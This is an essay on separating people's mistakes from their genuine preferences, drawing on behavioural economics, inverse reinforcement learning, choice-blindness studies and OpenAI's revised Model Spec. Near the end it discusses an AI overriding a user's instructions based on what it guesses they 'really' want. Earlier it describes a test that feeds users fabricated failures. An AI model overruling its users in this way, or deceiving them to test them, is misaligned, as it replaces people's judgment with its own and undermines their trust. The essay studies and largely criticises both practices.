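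One argument that Infante and colleagues criticize is Cass Sunstein and Thaler's well-known example of a cafeteria. Customers choose more of whatever food is displayed prominently, and Sunstein and Thaler want the manager to arrange the food so that customers do better by their own judgment. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary customer, and SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has all of these advantages. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is at the front of the counter, and they ask whether the same would be true of SuperReasoner.

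He might not be. He knows everything about the cake's ingredients and its effect on his health, and he could easily resist it. But he still has to decide whether he feels like cake, and seeing it at the front may make him feel like it. Better reasoning would remove that effect only if it were an error, and it need not be one. Similarly, it seems odd to value a mug twice as much because one already has it, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

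Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor estimates how far the patient distorted probabilities and gave extra weight to losses, removes both effects, and chooses a treatment based on the corrected preferences. This helps the patient if he misread the probabilities, but if losing his sight really does matter more to him than regaining it would, the doctor has removed something the patient cares about.

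Infante and colleagues accept that some corrections are uncontroversial. When several suppliers sell identical electricity and a household picks an expensive tariff, it is safe to assume that the household would rather pay less. The tariffs can be ranked by price, which doesn't depend on anyone's perceptions, but there is no such objective ranking for mugs or cream cakes.

I think this distinction also limits the critique. The probability of tails is as objective as the price of electricity. To call the gambler mistaken, Kőszegi and Rabin need to assume that she wants more money rather than less, and wants it equally on heads and tails, but not that she has a complete set of consistent preferences about everything. The woman in labour is different because no fact about the world determines which of her two choices expresses what she wants. Treating one of them as her real preference comes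 much closer to assuming an inner agent.

Defenders of correction have tried other ways to avoid the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural from structural rationality, roughly the difference between reasoning well and having attitudes that fit together. On the structural account, corrected preferences don't have to come from an inner agent, but people could often make their attitudes fit together in several ways. The mug's owner would be consistent if she valued it at $3.12 in both situations, or at $7.12, or at $5.

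Thoma (2020) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can withstand the critique if we rethink its moral basis. The framework is certainly less exposed to the critique than most, because it leaves the mug and the $5 unranked, whereas an inner agent would need to have a preference between them.

Robert Sugden, who holds that opportunity comes before welfare, would instead judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. We would then not need to separate mistakes from preferences. But the gambler has better opportunities with the old coin, where each bet pays at least as much as its counterpart, and she still ends up $2 worse off. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and points out limitations of his alternative.

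### Preferences that people make up as they choose

An owner may place no particular value on a mug until someone asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people often form their preferences as they choose, instead of recalling ones they already had. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the two figures convey the same information. They also express different preferences when they choose between options than when they rate or price them, so asking people what they want can change what they want.

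This would leave the evaluator worse off than with the lottery ticket, where there was at least a definite thrill to measure. If the mug's owner constructs her valuation when asked, there was no earlier valuation for further evidence to reveal. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers of AI systems should stop treating human preferences as a fixed target and pay attention to how their systems change them.

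People don't make up all their preferences in this way. Kanwal and Tran themselves cite evidence that choosing something changes how much people value it mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A parent wants a sick child to recover whether or not anyone asks. The wording of a question could move the value people put on a mug from about $3 to about $7, but presumably not to $1,000. For a preference like this, a range may be the most accurate answer an evaluator can give, and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives one.

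### Twenty-two unknowns and three observations

Econometricians face this circularity when they estimate people's goals from data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares dynamic discrete choice, a field of economics, with inverse reinforcement learning, a field of machine learning. Both infer what people want from a series of decisions, and they have arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

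Take a car that is in good, fair or poor condition, and an owner who decides every year whether to keep or replace it. There are three states and two actions. With unlimited data on her decisions, we would learn how often she replaces the car in each condition, which is three numbers. Rawat and Rust's formula for the number of unknowns behind them gives

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| = 1 + 3 + 18 = 22,

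where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The 1 is her discount factor, which measures how much next year matters to her compared with this year. The 3 are rewards. The 18 are her beliefs about the condition the car will be in next year: one probability for each present condition, each action and each possible result.

This count is approximate. The probabilities of the three results must add up to 1, so only 12 of the 18 can vary freely. There are also six rewards, one for each action in each condition, but the formula includes only three because it treats the others as known. A stricter count would be 1 + 6 + 12 = 19, still far more than 3.

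Economists close most of the gap by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about how the world changes are correct. We can then estimate the 18 probabilities from records of how cars wear out, instead of having to infer them from the owner's decisions.

| What we assume | Unknowns left | Observed quantities |
|---|---|---|
| One reward in each condition is known | 22 | 3 |
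| Her beliefs about the car are also correct | 4 | 3 |
| Her discount factor is also known | 3 | 3 |

With three unknowns and three observations, we can solve for the rewards. From the ratio between the probabilities of keeping and replacing the car, we can infer how much more she values one action than the other, counting future years. We can then use the known reward in each condition to calculate the unknown one.

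But assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about probabilities are correct, rules out a large class of mistakes. Suppose that when a driver's car is in poor condition, she keeps it half the time and replaces it the other half, so the two options must seem about equally good to her. A breakdown would cost her $1,000, and the real chance of one is 40%. If she knows this, the expected cost is $400, and keeping the car must have other advantages worth $400 to her. If she thinks the chance is only 10%, those advantages are worth just $100, and she loses $300 on average each time she keeps the car. An economist who assumes her beliefs are correct will always infer that the advantages are worth $400, and will conclude that a warning about breakdowns wouldn't help her.

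The economic models don't even include the random slips that noisy rationality allows for. They use the same formula for choice probabilities, but economists usually attribute the randomness to things that the person can see and the researcher can't. If the owner sometimes replaces a car that seems fine to the researcher, she may have heard a strange noise. So two researchers could fit the same formula to her decisions and disagree about whether the unusual ones were errors or good choices.

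Economists can also assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rust and three colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want only to win the game when they serve. This let them infer what servers believed about where to aim, and they attributed poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. The chess researchers also started by assuming the goal, and the assumption is just as plausible for people who play tennis for a living.

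The rewards that economists treat as known need a justification too. Sometimes there is a good one, as when researchers studying people who read fiction in instalments assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing further from it. But often economists are guessing, and Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong guess yields the wrong rewards while still fitting the observed decisions perfectly. One can fit any set of choice probabilities by taking the logarithm of each as the reward for that action. This amounts to saying that people want whatever they do, as with the greedy planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

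Watching the same person in a second environment can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that if the two environments work differently enough, her decisions in both determine her rewards up to a constant. The owner might move from a dry climate to a wet one, where cars rust faster. But we would again need to know what she believes about each climate, and a newcomer is especially likely to misjudge how fast cars rust.

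Some of these models have passed demanding tests. Todd and Wolpin estimated one from families in the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treated families would behave. This is good evidence that the model captured how people respond to the policy, but weaker evidence that it correctly separated their goals from their beliefs, because a model that gets both slightly wrong can still predict well as long as the beliefs stay the same.

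Newer machine-learning methods work directly from records of what people did and what happened next, without first estimating how the world changes. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume people have correct beliefs, though the assumption is less visible. They also say that researchers have done relatively little to find out whether people choose badly because they have false beliefs or because they can't work out the best choice. The largest application they know of inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. But if most drivers avoided a bridge because they overestimated its traffic, a method that assumed correct beliefs would infer that they disliked the bridge, and data from more such trips would strengthen that mistaken inference.

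## What evidence beyond observed choices could separate a mistake from an unusual goal?

If drivers avoid a bridge, you can't tell from records of their trips whether they dislike it or overestimate its traffic. But someone with access to the drivers could post the real delay on a sign and see whether they changed their route, time how long they hesitated at the turn-off, or ask them why they avoid the bridge.

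Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because for any goals the drivers might have, some planner could also produce their reactions, hesitations and answers. The extra evidence therefore helps only if we assume something about how it relates to what people want. Some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others.

### Making people fail on purpose

In *From Observation to Intervention*, published in October 2026, Lucas Biechy, Yuxiao Li, Zhonghao He and Tianyi Qiu ask when an AI system could tell that its user misperceives the world. They model the user's task as a multi-armed bandit, in which the user repeatedly picks from several options that each succeed at a fixed but unknown rate. After each pick, the user sees a success or a failure and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The user chooses the next option by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a random guess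 at each option's success rate from their current beliefs and taking the option with the highest guess. The observer sees the picks but not the results.

Now suppose that the user has a fixed bias in perception. They see a real success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then appears to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

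With u = 0.9 and v = 0.2, an option that succeeds 80% of the time seems to the user to succeed 76% of the time, and one that succeeds 50% of the time seems to succeed 55% of the time. This user acts exactly like someone with perfect perception whose options succeed 76% and 55% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that both users are equally likely to produce any given sequence of picks, however long anyone watches. They also trained programs to tell such users apart using up to 800 picks, and the programs were right half the time.

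This user will still come to favour the better option, so the confusion does little harm. But with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, one of the settings that Biechy and colleagues tested, the 80% option seems to succeed only 40% of the time and the 50% option 55%. The user will then drift toward the worse option, and an observer can't tell them from a sensible person for whom that option is better.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model, a user with this bias always recognises a success, but the more confident they are in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. They can get stuck on a poor option for ever. In one simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much value as unbiased ones after 1,000 picks.

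The same habit exposes them if the observer can make an option fail. Suppose a user's experience of an option amounts to five successes and one failure, so they expect it to succeed 83% of the time. The observer then makes it fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user counts five successes in 22 tries and lowers the estimate to 23%. A user who sees every failure as a success counts 21 in 22 and raises it to 95%. The unbiased user will probably switch to another option, while the biased user will probably stay. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the bias and the initial confidence are strong enough, the observer can make the user's next pick as reliable a test as they like by using a long enough run of failures. In a simulation with these numbers, about 16 failures were enough to classify 95% of users correctly.

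The bias in that simulation was so extreme that, at 83% confidence, the user recognised only about one failure in 3,600. Biechy and colleagues have no data from people, but when they had a small language model play the user, it reported failures as successes at most 35% of the time. They also tried a gentler test, in which the observer can't dictate the user's picks and makes an option fail only when the user chooses it. This test worked on the extreme bias in about 27 rounds, but it did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds on a milder bias, under which the user starts by misreading about nine failures in ten.

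Forced failures can also fail to reveal a fixed bias. A user who misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0) sees a forced failure just as an unbiased user does, so the two remain indistinguishable. If v is 0.2, the biased user will mistake one in five forced failures for a success, and the two users' beliefs will diverge. Biechy and colleagues don't calculate how well a test based on this difference would work.

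Even where the test works, it can distinguish bias from circumstances, but not from unusual goals. Every user in the model wants successes and chooses by Thompson sampling, so only their perception and their options are in doubt. If one option were a lottery ticket, a man who kept buying tickets after 16 losses would count as biased, because an unbiased user would have given up. But he may remember every loss and still enjoy waiting for the draw. People who keep going to watch a losing football team would also count as biased.

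We could learn more about his goals from a different experiment. His willingness to pay $3 shows only that his overestimate of the $1 return and the value of the thrill add up to $2. We could offer him a ticket with the same odds and prizes but an instant draw. If he would pay only $1.20 for it, the days of waiting seem to be worth $1.80 to him, and he overestimates the return by 20 cents. This assumes that he is equally wrong about both tickets and that an instant draw gives him no thrill. The second assumption might be false, since people who buy scratch cards may find instant draws thrilling too.

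Experiments like these burden the people they test. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, because users would lose trust or leave. The test can also mislead people who reason well. An unbiased user who rightly expected an option to work 83% of the time expects 23% after the failures, and may abandon something that was serving them well. Biechy and colleagues want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and would allow only low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, with evidence they can check. Zhu and colleagues' AI assistant, which learned about its user from the suggestions the user rejected, is easier to defend because every suggestion was real and the user could turn it down.

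### How long people take to decide

If a man picks A over B three times in four, his choices alone cannot show whether he was careless or cared little which he got. His response times might help. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time Will Tell* that response times can sometimes reveal which option a person prefers, without any assumption about the pattern of their random errors.

Without response times, we need an assumption about errors even to say that someone prefers what they usually pick. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea on 60% of mornings. On those mornings coffee seems better to her by 1 unit, and on the other 40% tea seems better by 3. On average, tea seems better by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units, although she usually chooses coffee. Noisy rationality rules this out by assuming that errors are equally likely in both directions, and nobody can check that assumption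 from her choices.

Her speed would give her away. People generally decide faster when one option seems much better than the other, so she should choose tea quickly and coffee slowly. If she is not much quicker when she chooses tea, we can reject this explanation and conclude that she prefers coffee. In the notation of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, she does so if

F(tea)(t) ≤ p / (1 − p) × F(coffee)(t) for every time t,

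where p is the share of mornings on which she chooses coffee, F(coffee)(t) is the share of her coffee choices that take no longer than t, and F(tea)(t) is the same for tea.

We can restate this condition in terms of deadlines. Pick a time limit, throw away every choice that took longer, and count the rest. If coffee is at least level with tea whatever the limit, she likes coffee at least as much. Here are invented figures for two people who each choose 100 times:

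| Time limit | Anna: coffee | Anna: tea | Ben: coffee | Ben: tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| 2 seconds | 45 | 28 | 25 | 39 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Anna and Ben choose coffee equally often. Whatever time limit we set, Anna's choices within it include more coffee than tea, so she likes coffee at least as much as tea. Ben's quick choices are mostly for tea, so we can't tell which he prefers.

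The reasoning behind the condition is short. If a bigger difference always means a faster choice, every time limit corresponds to some minimum difference d. Coffee's lead at that limit means that coffee is ahead by more than d at least as often as tea is. The average difference between the drinks is

∫ [P(coffee ahead by more than d) − P(tea ahead by more than d)] dd,

taken over all d from zero upward. If the bracket is never negative, the average can't be negative either.

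If we also assume that errors are symmetric, we can use response times to compare the sizes of preferences. Suppose a woman picks thrillers over comedies 80% of the time and thrillers over westerns 60% of the time. She may like westerns better than comedies, or her choices about westerns may just be more erratic. To find out which, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take her response times when she chose the preferred option in each pair, and compare the times at the (1 − p)/p percentile. For comedies this is 0.2/0.8, the slowest time among the fastest quarter of her thriller choices. For westerns it is 0.4/0.6, the slowest among the fastest two thirds. If errors are symmetric, each of these is the time she takes when thrillers seem ahead by exactly twice their average lead. So if the time is 3 seconds for comedies and 2 for westerns, thrillers have a smaller lead over comedies, which means she prefers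 comedies to westerns.

All of this depends on close decisions taking longer. Psychologists have good evidence for that in tasks where the experimenter knows the answer, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. It also holds for favourite colours, when people rate how much they like each one. Some of the evidence about risk and waiting for money is less independent, because the researchers assumed a pattern of errors to infer from people's choices how close the options were. The method can tolerate random delays, such as interruptions, as long as they don't systematically reverse the link between speed and ease.

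Comparing the strength of two people's preferences is harder. If a hospital can give only one of two patients the treatment they prefer, a quick answer from one of them may show a strong preference, or only that this patient decides everything quickly.

Response times also do little to reveal consistent mistakes. They help us separate random errors from what a person's choices favour on average, but consistent errors are part of that average. The man in the shop may buy his ticket without hesitating because he is certain that it returns $3. A doctor who neglects prevalence probably orders the risky procedure sooner than a colleague who does the calculation. When Alice stops for donuts on her way to the vegetarian cafe, we would take a quick decision as a sign that she strongly prefers them, but she may have decided quickly only because she didn't think about it.

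### What people say

We could ask the man why he buys the ticket. If he says that he expects to lose about a dollar and likes planning how he would spend the prize, he has told us what he believes and what he values, which we could not learn from watching years of his Friday purchases. People rely on such answers constantly, and a value learner should not ignore them.

Psychologists have found that people can be badly wrong about the reasons for their own choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Although all four pairs were identical, 40% of the shoppers preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% preferred the pair on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all of them denied that it had influenced them when the experimenters suggested it.

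Ben Newell and David Shanks have since questioned what this result means. The shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right. If each pair seemed at least as good as the one before, they would have preferred the last one, and "it seemed better made" could be an honest account of why they chose it.

Experiments on choice blindness are harder to explain this way. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. In a later experiment with jam and tea, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

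Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reported in 2012 that the trick also works with moral opinions, where people usually have more at stake than in judging a stranger's face or a spoonful of jam. They gave 160 people a questionnaire that secretly reversed two statements after people had rated them, so that their answers now expressed the opposite view. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversals, and many argued for a position they had rejected minutes earlier.

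People can be wrong about why they made a choice and still know what they want. Nisbett and Wilson were writing about the causes of choices, and they allowed that people know more than an observer does about their own feelings, evaluations and plans. Choice blindness is probably strongest where preferences are weak, which would fit the evidence that Kanwal and Tran cite. So an evaluator can trust "I want my child to get well" much more than "I chose this doctor because of her training".

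Even a sincere answer comes from the reasoning being judged. If the man in the shop hates to think of himself as foolish, he may persuade himself after the purchase that he was paying for the thrill. His explanation will then fit the purchase without being independent evidence of his goal, much as checking Roxanne's fuel gauge against itself couldn't show that it was accurate.

An evaluator learns more from questions whose answers could contradict the buyer's story, such as how much he thinks the ticket returns on average. If he says $2.50, he doesn't expect to lose a dollar, whatever he said earlier. If he says $1 and would still pay $3, his account of the thrill looks much more credible.

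Regret comes after the event, when people often know more than they did when they chose. Armstrong used it as his example of a normative assumption, in the case of the sword and the iPhone. But regret also depends on luck. A man who buys a losing lottery ticket may be sorry that he lost rather than that he played. The winner won't be sorry, although he made the same bet. Regret can also reflect a change of circumstances. If a woman who asked for an anaesthetic during labour regrets it a week later, she is judging the decision when she is no longer in pain. Her regret shows which choice she favours now, but not whether she made a mistake at the time.

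### Deciding to trust instructions

Designers of AI systems can't wait for psychologists to settle how well people know their own minds. Hundreds of millions of people already give these systems instructions, and each system has to treat them as some kind of evidence about what its users want.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's 29 October 2026 announcement of a revision, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Under the revised approach, models are meant to serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

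The word "ordinarily" allows for other evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the Model Spec covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand a user's intentions and preferences. However, while a user can ask for a one-sided answer, the model should not give one merely because it guesses that the user would like it.

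The revision also says that when an instruction may be a mistake, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think again. The passage, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), rejects following instructions only literally, because this fails people in cases they didn't foresee. It also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgment with the model's. If someone is about to send an angry email they may regret, the model can say so, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In the terms used earlier, the model may use a guess about someone's idealised preferences to start a conversation, but not to overrule them.

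Suppose our doctor tells such a model to book the risky prenatal procedure for a patient with a positive result. The model could mention that only about 2% of such results are correct and leave the decision to the doctor and her patient. The doctor's response would help show whether the instruction was a mistake. If she is surprised and cancels the booking, she had probably neglected prevalence. If she already knew the figure and explains that this patient would accept the procedure at any chance above 1%, the instruction was not a mistake. Giving her a true figure tests her without the deception that a forced failure requires.

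The test can still mislead. A doctor may stand by her instruction because she doesn't want to look careless. The information may also change the goal along with the belief. After we tell the man in the shop the real odds, he may be willing to pay only $1 for a ticket. He may have believed that it returned $3, or he may have had a thrill worth $2 that we spoiled by making him think about the odds. We can't tell which from the price he will now pay.

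OpenAI's reasons for relying on instructions are mostly moral. In March 2026 it explained that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and that training models to obey or refuse instructions based on its own view of what is good for society would mean judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This argument doesn't depend on people being good at knowing what they want, so the evidence from stockings and photographs does little to weaken it. But the argument also does little to show that instructions accurately reflect what people want, since someone can have the right to make a decision and still get it wrong.

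Trusting instructions is thus a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense, and OpenAI has made it publicly, so people can object to it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has asked people where they disagree with the balance it has struck, and that it admits its models don't yet fully follow the document. Mowshowitz likes the discussion of following the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, but complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, and so give little guidance in hard cases.

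Mistakes are hard to identify when a person's instructions conflict, as the pregnant woman's choices did before and during labour. For example, a smoker might tell his AI assistant in January never to let him order cigarettes, then tell it one night in March to order some. A rule of following the later instruction would settle what the assistant does, but it would not show which instruction was the mistake.
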